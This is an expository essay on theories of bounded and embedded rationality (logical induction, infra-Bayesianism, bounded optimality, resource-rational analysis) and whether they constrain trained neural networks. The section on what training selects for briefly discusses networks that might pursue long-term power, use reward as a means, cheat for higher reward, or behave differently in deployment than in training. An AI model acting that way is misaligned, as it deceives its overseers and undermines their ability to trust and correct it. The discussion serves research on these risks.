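# Bounded and embedded theories of rationality, and whether they constrain trained neural networks

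## Ideal agents, trained networks and the theories proposed between them

A theory of rationality sets out how an agent should form beliefs and choose actions. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The classical theories, which mathematicians, philosophers and economists developed between the 1920s and the 1950s, concern an agent that can compute anything instantly and stands outside the world it reasons about. No physical agent is like this, and researchers have since proposed theories for agents with limits. Four of these come up repeatedly in discussions of artificial intelligence: logical induction, infra-Bayesianism, bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis. The most capable artificial agents are now neural networks trained on very large amounts of data. They too have limits, but nobody built them to satisfy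 any of the four theories, so it is an open question whether the theories are much use for understanding how they behave.

### Norms, descriptions and the ideal agent

A normative theory states how an agent ought to reason or act, and a descriptive theory states how an agent actually does. *Bounded Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms, the standard definition of the natural numbers, determine which sums are correct. A psychologist can infer almost nothing from them about how a seven-year-old adds or which mistakes the child will make, but needs them to recognize a mistake. The distinction is somewhat less clear for theories of bounded rationality, because their norms incorporate facts about the agent's limits. They are still normative theories, so a claim that a network follows one needs separate evidence.

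The classical norm describes an ideal agent, which has coherent probabilities and fixed preferences and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Finding that action takes it no time or effort. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. If utility is just money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5, and the same bet with a two-thirds chance of losing is worth nothing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, whether or not it calculates any of this. The axioms require that the agent can rank any two gambles and that its rankings don't go in circles. If it ranks one gamble between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good to it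 as the middle one. Mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, must not reverse the agent's preference.

The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment. It starts with more weight on environments that shorter programs can generate, shifts weight toward those that predict its observations well, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, so its hypotheses, which are all computable, do not include AIXI itself, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*.

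### Coherence, calibration and regret

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability: none is below 0 or above 1, a tautology gets 1, and the probabilities of two incompatible claims add up to the probability that one or the other is true. The best-known argument for coherence is that an agent with incoherent probabilities can be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens.

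Suppose an agent gives probability 0.51 to rain tomorrow and 0.51 to no rain. It should then be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. The two tickets together cost $1.02 and pay $1, so the agent loses two cents whatever the weather. (The figures come from *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology.) If the agent had instead given each outcome 0.49, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from it for 98 cents and collect $1. Any violation of the probability axioms exposes the agent to a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and, with some restrictions on the bets allowed, obeying the axioms protects it from such a loss.

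How much this proves is disputed. The longer article of the same name in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the agent can refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker who took the other side of each bet would hand it a sure gain. So the argument shows only that the agent is exposed to loss, and nobody is placing bets against most language models. Still, the two 0.51s are a defect even without a bookmaker, because whatever the weather does, they cannot both match how often it rains and how often it does not.

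An agent is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives probability 70% turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is separate from coherence, which concerns how an agent's probabilities fit together. A forecaster in the Sahara who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning is coherent, because the two probabilities add up to 100%, but poorly calibrated, because it rarely rains there.

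The usual measure of how well an agent acts is regret, which is how much less reward it earns than the best available policy would. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of pulls and another pays $1 on 40%. Over 100 pulls, the best policy is to play only the first machine, which earns $60 on average. An agent that alternates between the machines earns $50 on average, so its regret is $10. An agent that doesn't know at the start which machine pays more cannot avoid some regret, and theorists mostly study how fast that regret grows. If regret per pull shrinks toward zero, the agent has in effect found the better machine.

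### Four assumptions that no physical agent meets

The ideal agent rests on at least four assumptions that fail for anything made of matter.

An ideal agent has *logical omniscience*, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it believes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the axioms of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A coherent agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, and uncertainty about mathematics becomes a kind of irrationality. The Dutch book argument leads to the same requirement, since a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the agent does not can take its money.

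Even checking one's beliefs for consistency is infeasible. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered a person with 140 logically independent beliefs. There are 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², ways to mark those beliefs true or false, and checking them all would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. The article calls these combinations "pairs", which must be a slip, because 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.

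*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. It fails, for example, when an agent watches a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time. Each head triples the odds on the heads-heavy coin, and each tail cuts them to a third. The agent keeps switching forever between being more than 99% sure of one wrong coin and more than 99% sure of the other. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list endless oscillation among the problems that can occur without realizability, along with poor calibration and poor estimates of averages and causes.

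One guarantee for Bayesian agents holds even without realizability. It concerns log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability an agent gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. If an agent starts with probability *w* on a hypothesis and updates by Bayes' rule, its total log loss will exceed that hypothesis's by at most log(1/*w*). If *w* is one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits, however long the sequence. The guarantee covers only predictions, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

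The next assumption is *free computation*, which means that the ideal agent acts at once on the results of however much calculation the choice requires. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) mentions a chess program that chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so. People often confuse this assumption with logical omniscience, which is similar. But an agent could have free computation without knowing the digits of π, in which case it should keep computing. If computing uses time or resources, the agent has to decide when to stop. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the classical theory, noted in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

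Finally, the ideal agent is *separate from its environment*, like someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but whom nothing in the game can alter. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make this comparison in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's division of mind from matter. A robot, by contrast, is embedded in its environment, because its processor is an object in the room and something can fall on it. A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the embedded agent, which does not fit inside the agent. Losing separation therefore means losing realizability too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of two AIXI agents in one world, each facing an environment that its own hypotheses leave out.

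### Simon's proposal and the theories after it

Philosophers have often treated results about ideal agents as final, without then adding the limits that real agents have. Defenders of ideal agents compare them to the frictionless surfaces of introductory physics. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists later add friction to their models.

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, made the first influential attempt to add it. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) listed what the classical theory demands: a definite payoff for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of the payoffs, and known outcomes or at least known probabilities. Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted to replace them with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms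 actually have. In one of his examples, a person selling a house gets offers one at a time. The seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it, a strategy Simon called satisficing.

Simon also tried the idea on chess. In the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon looked only for moves leading to clearly won positions and dropped a move when he found a good reply to it. He estimated that this took fewer than 100 lines of play, but the estimate was rough and came from only two test positions. His more lasting idea is that limits on computation are part of the problem's constraints, along with the facts of the outside world. A rational choice is then one that is good given those limits. Simon left open what the best design for a limited agent would be, and Russell and Subramanian later complained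 that his approach could optimize the acceptable price in some problems but never the structure of the agent.

Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis continue Simon's line. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism came out of worries about the foundations of probability. The four theories drop different assumptions:

| Theory | Assumption it drops | What it puts in its place |
|---|---|---|
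| Logical induction | Logical omniscience | Probabilities from which no efficient betting strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profit |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Realizability (and, in one version, separation) | Sets of probability distributions instead of a single one |
| Bounded optimality | Free computation | The best program that a given machine can run in a given environment |
| Resource-rational analysis | Free computation | The best balance between the quality of a decision and the cost of computing it |

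None of these theories drops all four assumptions. Bounded optimality, for instance, counts every step of computation against the agent, but Russell and Subramanian still define the agent and the environment as two separate systems that exchange percepts and actions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is the version of infra-Bayesianism that drops this separation, and Wyeth and Hutter class it with the decision theories for embedded agents.

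### What training selects for

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Gradient descent sets the weights by repeatedly computing a loss, which measures how bad the output was, and changing each weight slightly to reduce it. For language models the loss is normally the log loss, which is one bit if the network gave probability one half to the token that came next and two bits if it gave a quarter. A later stage of training often uses a reward instead, for example for code that passes its tests, and strengthens whatever computation led to the reward.

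Training selects for low loss or high reward on the training data. This can produce rationality as a by-product, but no part of the procedure measures it. The log loss on a body of text is a sum over separate predictions, and no term compares the network's answer to "Will it rain?" in one place with its answer to "Will it stay dry?" in another. People also write a lot of incoherent text, which a good predictor has to predict too.

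Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against reading a network's reward as its utility function. Reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and the resulting agent need not value reward at all. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, developed this idea into a model of selection. If picking up trash earns reward when trash is near, training strengthens the circuits that produce trash-grabbing, whatever those circuits are for. Several different sets of motives can therefore earn the maximum reward. A network might want reward itself, want long-term power and treat reward as a means to it, or have a patchwork of habits that happens to suit the training tasks. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that networks with these different motives can behave identically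 in training and differently in deployment. Current models also don't reach the maximum reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many of them finish training without ever having tried ways of cheating that would have scored higher. If so, these networks don't maximize their reward even on the tasks they were trained on.

For prediction, however, Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing the training of a large model on internet text as a resource-limited approximation of the ideal predictor inside AIXI, one that improves with scale. They describe their theoretical arguments about how far current methods can go as neither complete nor conclusive, which seems right. Even if networks approach an ideal predictor as they grow, we still would not know how close a network of a given size has come, or on which questions.

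### When a theory constrains a network

It is too easy to make a theory of rationality fit. Take any network, give utility 1 to exactly what it did and 0 to everything else, and it has maximized utility. Economists in the tradition of Milton Friedman accept models on which people merely behave "as if" they maximize something, possibly under constraints. Simon's question was how people manage to solve hard problems with small resources, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, answering it takes a model that predicts better than a fitted optimization does. The same standard is reasonable for networks. A theory constrains a network if it rules out, at realistic amounts of computation, behavior that the network could otherwise show. For that, three things have to hold:

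1. The network meets the premises of the theory, at least approximately.
2. The theory predicts something at a finite amount of computation.
3. The prediction could have failed.

The classical theory fails the first condition because no network is logically omniscient. The second condition excludes theorems that hold only in the limit. If a theorem guarantees that an agent's probabilities eventually become coherent, with no bound on when, any behavior over the first trillion steps is compatible with it. The made-up utility function above fails the third condition.

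Whether it is enough for an agent to meet the realizability assumption approximately depends on which conclusion one wants to draw. If the agent in the earlier fair-coin example has hypotheses of 51% and 49% heads, instead of 75% and 25%, it very nearly meets the assumption. Its forecasts are then never off by more than one percentage point, but its beliefs about which coin it is watching still swing back and forth forever.

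## Logical induction: probabilities that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction drops the requirement of logical omniscience by weakening the Dutch book argument. A reasoner fails the weaker criterion only if someone can win an unlimited amount from it at limited risk, using bets that don't take too long to find. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) states this criterion exactly, constructs an algorithm that meets it, and proves that many properties of good mathematical reasoning follow from it.

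### Prices, traders and plausible wealth

The setting is a market in mathematical claims that opens once a day, forever. A *deductive process* outputs a finite list of proved sentences each day and never withdraws one. On day *n* it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

Each day the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and it has to buy and sell at these prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%. Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day *n*.

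A *trader* is a program that bets against the reasoner. On day *n* it outputs a formula that determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficient if the time it takes to write this formula grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*².

The number of shares must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, a trader could profit at the reasoner's expense from any price given to a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. At 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. The trader would buy below 50 cents and sell at or above it. A continuous strategy that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

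On any given day most sentences are still undecided, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every world that is still *plausible*, meaning every way of marking all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the deductive process's list true. A trader's plausible wealth is the value of its cash and shares in each of these worlds. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if its plausible wealth, over all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if its prices are computable and no efficient trader exploits it.

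Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears, some plausible worlds make the sentence false, and in those worlds the trader has lost everything it paid. If the proof appears on day 10, each of the trader's shares is worth $1 in every plausible world, and each later purchase earns another 50 cents. The trader never risks more than $5 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the reasoner.

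A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### Any finite number of errors is allowed

Suppose now that each day the reasoner prices a new sentence at 0.4 and its negation at 0.5. A trader that buys one share of each pays 90 cents. In every plausible world exactly one of the two shares is worth $1, so the trader is sure to gain 10 cents a day. If this continues forever, the trader's gains are unlimited and the reasoner is not a logical inductor. The criterion permits limited gains, such as the $100 the trader would make if the mispricing stopped after 1,000 days.

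By the same reasoning, a trader can profit from each day's gap, which is the difference between $1 and the sum of the two prices. It buys both shares when the prices add up to less than $1 and sells both when they add up to more, tapering its trades toward zero for very small gaps so that the strategy stays continuous. This trader never loses money, so if the reasoner is a logical inductor, the sizes of the gaps over all days must add up to a finite total. The criterion allows any finite total, even $100 trillion.

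Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are set to zero. So no finite record of prices can confirm or refute the claim that a reasoner is a logical inductor. The criterion alone does not constrain a network, because it rules out nothing the network might do in a finite number of steps.

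### How the algorithm sets its prices

For every deductive process, some program satisfies the criterion. The program simulates the traders and chooses prices at which they cannot make money.

There are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm starts by listing them. It pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and stops each program at its limit. A program that has not produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.

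Many of these traders would lose without limit, so the algorithm gives each one a budget. With a budget of *b* dollars, the algorithm scales down the trader's purchases and sales so that the trader cannot lose more than *b* dollars in any plausible world. If the trader would never have lost that much, its trades stay the same. Since nobody can tell in advance how much a successful trader needs to risk, the algorithm runs a copy of every trader with every whole-number budget.

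The algorithm then pools the copies. The *k*-th trader joins on day *k*, and the algorithm multiplies the trades of that trader's copy with budget *b* by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights shrink fast enough that the copies together can never lose more than $2. If one copy has unlimited gains, its weighted gains are also unlimited, and a $2 loss cannot cancel them. So if any efficient trader exploits the prices, the pool does too.

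The last step is to find prices that the pool cannot exploit. Suppose a rule raises each price by the number of shares the pool would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the pool would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Because the pool's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. For instance, if the pool would buy 2 × (0.7 − *p*) shares of a sentence at price *p*, the price is unchanged at 0.7, where the pool buys nothing. If the pool would buy at any price, the price is unchanged only at $1, and nobody can profit from a share that cost $1. Similarly, the pool may sell at $0, but it earns nothing by doing so.

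The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries sets of rational prices one by one until it finds one at which the pool gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. The pool therefore gains at most $1 in total. This means the pool does not exploit these prices, so no efficient trader does.

These figures also imply a limit on the algorithm's errors at every finite stage, which the criterion does not. The pool never gains more than $1 and the other copies never lose more than $2, so the copy of the *k*-th trader with budget *b* can gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. With a budget of $1, that is $6,144 for the tenth trader and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth. The limit is therefore informative only about patterns that a trader very near the top of the list can detect.

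### What a logical inductor eventually gets right

The theorems all have the same kind of proof: if the prices lacked the property in question, some efficient trader could exploit them.

For every sentence φ, Pₙ(φ) converges to a limit as *n* grows. Otherwise the price would swing back and forth forever, and a trader could keep buying low and selling high without ever holding more than one share. The limiting probabilities are coherent, with value 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences that the theory refutes, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that it can neither prove nor refute. When used to predict a sequence of observations, they are at least as good, up to a constant factor, as the universal predictor that AIXI uses.

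But convergence is a weak property. A reasoner could give probability 1 to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until the program finishes, and still converge.

*Provability induction* rules that out in the long run. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are theorems, and a program can write down the *n*-th one in time polynomial in *n*, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and takes enormously longer to run on each successive input. The sentence "on input *n*, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program would prove it. For large *n*, a logical inductor gives this sentence a probability near 1 by day *n*, long before the run could finish. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below, say, 95 cents, wait for the proof, and repeat,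 never risking more than $1.

A related theorem covers the three sentences "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" about input *n*. The probabilities that the inductor assigns them on day *n* add up to nearly 1 once *n* is large, even while it cannot predict which one is true.

*Calibration.* Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the theory can decide, and look at the days on which Pₙ(φₙ) is between *a* and *b*. If there are infinitely many such days and the share of true sentences among them settles down, it settles between *a* and *b*. (Strictly, days on which the price is very close to *a* or *b* count only in part, to keep the trader's strategy continuous.)

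The proviso about settling down is necessary. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on a different, very remote digit of π. The reasonable probability for each sentence is 50%. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next block of 10,000 is false, at most 10% are. For such sequences, the theorem guarantees only that the share of true sentences keeps returning to the right range.

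*Pseudorandom sequences.* If the share of true sentences is *p* in a sequence and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches *p*. These rules include ones that depend continuously on the inductor's own prices.

### Which digits of π remain uncertain

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this last theorem in their abstract with the claim "the *n*th digit of π is a 7". They write that if late digits are difficult to predict, a logical inductor learns to give the claim a probability of about 10% for large *n*. But by their own definition of efficiency, the digits are not difficult to predict, because known algorithms compute the *n*th digit in time polynomial in *n*. A trader can therefore compute the digit on day *n* and bet on it.

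Provability induction applies to this case. We can build a sequence whose *n*th member is "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" if that is true and "the *n*th digit of π is not a 7" if it isn't. This is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. This is demanding for a bounded reasoner, because it must eventually be almost certain on day *n* whether the *n*th digit is a 7, rather than staying near 10%, even though the digits follow no evident pattern.

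The formal example in the body of *Logical Induction* uses the digit at position Ack(*n*, *n*) instead. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(3, 3) is 61 but Ack(4, 4) is too large to write out in the observable universe. The sentence about the digit is still short because it only names the position. Assuming that no rule of the permitted kind picks out positions with more or fewer 7s than usual, the probability on day *n* that the digit is a 7 does approach 10%. Each digit's probability moves to 0 or 1 only much later, once the deductive process reaches that digit.

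It is less clear whether the theorem applies to the 2ⁿ-th digit. Nobody knows how to compute this digit in time polynomial in *n*, so a trader presumably can't bet on it profitably without help. But the inductor may compute for far longer each day than any of its traders. If it has had time to find the digit, its prices can reveal it to the traders, and the theorem no longer guarantees 10%. The theorem applies only to digits that neither the traders nor the inductor can compute in time.

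### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so the inductor must also price sentences about its own prices. According to the introspection theorem, its probabilities for statements about its own current prices become accurate. Suppose each sentence φₙ in an efficiently computable sequence is assigned a range. On day *n*, the inductor gives some probability to the statement that Pₙ(φₙ) lies in that range. This probability approaches 1 when Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the range by at least a small margin, and 0 when it is outside by at least that margin. The margin can shrink toward zero as *n* grows.

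The margin is there because of self-referential sentences, such as "on day *n*, the probability of this sentence is below 80%". The inductor's probability for sentences of this form approaches 80% so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 80% it will fall on.

Another group of theorems concerns the inductor's trust in its own future beliefs. Today's probability for φₙ comes to equal today's expectation of the probability that the inductor will give φₙ on some later day. If the inductor expected that probability to be higher, today's probability would be too low. Garrabrant and colleagues also show, roughly, that conditional on the inductor later giving φₙ more than 95%, its current probability for φₙ is at least about 95%. The theorem again blurs the threshold slightly, because with a sharp threshold it would be false for a sentence such as "my later probability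 for this sentence will be below 50%", which is false whenever the later probability is above 50%.

In the long run, this rules out a predictable difference between what an inductor believes and what it expects to believe later. It does not ensure that the inductor's future beliefs will be accurate by any particular date.

### The price of covering every trader

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal". They give no figure for it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. They don't intend logical inductors for practical use and compare them to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run.

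Much of the computation goes to handling the traders. The algorithm adds a new trader to the pool every day, and it cannot ignore those far down the list. Unlimited gains multiplied by 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ are still unlimited, so if only traders far down the list can detect some pattern, the algorithm must eventually include them. Defining efficiency more strictly, for example by admitting only traders that run in time proportional to *n*², makes the inductor faster but lets it miss more patterns.

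There is also no general way to calculate how long one has to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. One could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, the price settles somewhere below $1, so it eventually falls below some threshold after the day calculated for it. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, so no program can calculate these days for every theorem and threshold.

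This result rules out a single computable bound for all theorems, but it allows useful bounds for narrower questions, and results about small, fixed classes of bettors provide some. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical induction currently offers no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. A predictive theory of bounded rationality would need such estimates. *ARCHES* suggests that a theory with them could let researchers skip machine learning experiments whose outcomes it already predicts.

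### The five-and-ten problem

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not act. The obvious way to build an agent from it is to calculate the expected utility of each action, supposing the agent takes it, and then choose the best one. This can fail even in a very easy choice. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and more money is better. If its probabilities happen to imply that it would get nothing by taking the ten, it takes the five.

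A trader who spots the error cannot profit by correcting it, because a bet on what happens *if* the agent takes the ten is void whenever the agent takes the five. The expected value of taking the ten is a ratio whose denominator is the probability that the agent takes the ten. As that probability approaches zero, almost any value of the ratio becomes compatible with the criterion. The agent can therefore keep taking the five forever while its beliefs remain those of a logical inductor.

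Scott Garrabrant pointed out the obstacle in 2017. If the agent occasionally acted at random, it would sometimes take the ten, and the bets would pay out. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) agree that randomizing helps but don't want to require it for rationality, because an agent may sometimes have no source of randomness that its environment cannot predict.

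### Agents that test promises of reward

Their own theory concerns an agent that faces one decision problem after another. Each time, it picks one of finitely many options, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Nothing in the theory defines what the other options would have paid. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each problem and promises a certain reward for it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, relative to some set of hypotheses, if it satisfies two conditions:

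1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. In these tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent like this solves the five-and-ten problem. Suppose taking the five gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the ten gives 1. The hypothesis "take the ten and receive 1" is correct in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate of its reward must be 1. Since it may not overestimate its reward on average, it must take the ten in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

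Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if one of the options always gives at least some amount of reward, and an efficient program can identify both the option and the amount, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least that high. The same is true of options whose rewards are pseudorandom, with the average reward in place of the guaranteed one. For example, if the agent chooses in round *t* between the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and a guaranteed reward, and it cannot predict the digits, it learns to take the guaranteed reward when that is above 0.5 and the digit when it is below.

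The theory also covers problems that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option in this same problem and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to pick, and therefore that the other one was better, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent settles on the sure 0.5, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

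By the usual measure, that agent has a regret of 0.5 in every round, since the option it doesn't choose would have given a reward of 1. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that regret is the wrong standard for such problems, and support this with a second example. Let *p* be the probability that the agent picks option A. The reward for option A is 0.25 + *p*/2, and the reward for option B is *p*/4 higher. An agent that always picks A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that always picks B gets 0.25 and has no regret. The example is persuasive, but it depends on rewards that change with the agent's probabilities, unlike those of a slot machine.

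An auction among the hypotheses produces an agent of this kind. Each hypothesis starts with no money, receives a small allowance every round, and bids the reward it promises or all the money it has, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but the allowance later lets them be tested again. This method takes far less computation than logical induction. If the hypotheses run within a certain time limit, the agent must use more time per round than that limit, but only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.

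The agent can take a very large number of rounds to learn to take the ten. One allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest gives the *i*-th hypothesis 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the five, and the first to recommend the ten is the hundredth. Its allowances must add up to more than 0.5 before it can win an auction, which takes over 10²⁰⁰⁰ rounds. Until then the agent takes the five. A different allowance or a better ordering would shorten the wait, but the criterion requires neither. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. They also argue that no theory could specify how best to spend, for example, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

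When two of these agents play a game against each other, the theory leaves even their behavior in the limit largely open. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two boundedly rational inductive agents can end up either cooperating or defecting almost all the time. The theorem guarantees each player only the payoff it could secure with a fixed choice against the most hostile opponent, which in this game is the payoff from mutual defection.

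## Infra-Bayesianism and other theories for agents inside their environment

Infra-Bayesianism is closer to Bayesian reasoning than logical induction is. The agent has hypotheses, a prior over them and a rule for updating, but a hypothesis may describe only part of the environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the theory in a series of posts, which Kosoy discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). Statisticians and economists had long used sets of probability distributions to represent uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel mainly added a connection to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error.

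### Hypotheses that are partly right

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every observation, and Bayes' rule scores the hypothesis on all of them together. A hypothesis that is right about one part of the world and badly wrong about another can therefore lose to one that is mediocre everywhere.

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits are always 0 and the odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips. It has two hypotheses. Under the first, each even bit is 0 with probability 99% and each odd bit is 1 with probability 99%. Under the second, each even bit is 1 with probability 60% and the odd bits are fair coin flips. The first hypothesis has an average log loss of about 3.3 bits per pair, nearly all of it from the odd bits, and the second has about 2.3, so the agent becomes practically certain of the second. If offered even odds, it will bet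 that the next even bit is 1 and lose every time.

A better list of hypotheses would fix this example, but no list fixes the problem in general. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability. The predictor's log loss on this sequence is at least one bit per step, so it does no better than random guessing. Generating the sequence takes only slightly more computation than running the predictor. Anything in the environment that can simulate the agent could produce it, including another agent with similar code. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue more generally, in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, that the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it, so a family of hypotheses that included an exact description of it would be intractably large.

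Learning theorists usually deal with this by assuming nothing about the environment and asking only that the agent do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that such guarantees are hard to get beyond learning from labeled examples. In reinforcement learning, they usually require an infeasible amount of data.

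### Credal sets and worst-case choice

The useful fact about the sequence above is that its even bits are 0. An infra-Bayesian agent can have exactly this as a hypothesis, which corresponds to the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are 0, whatever probabilities they assign to the odd bits.

A set like this is a *credal set*, meaning that it is nonempty, convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members). The agent assigns no probabilities to the members. It values each action at its lowest expected reward under any member, and picks the action with the highest value.

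*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either color less when the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red explains this, because a bet on red and a bet on black from the same urn would have to be worth $100 together. Suppose a person's credal set for the second urn contains every probability of red from 40% to 60%. Under the rule, each bet on that urn is then worth $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

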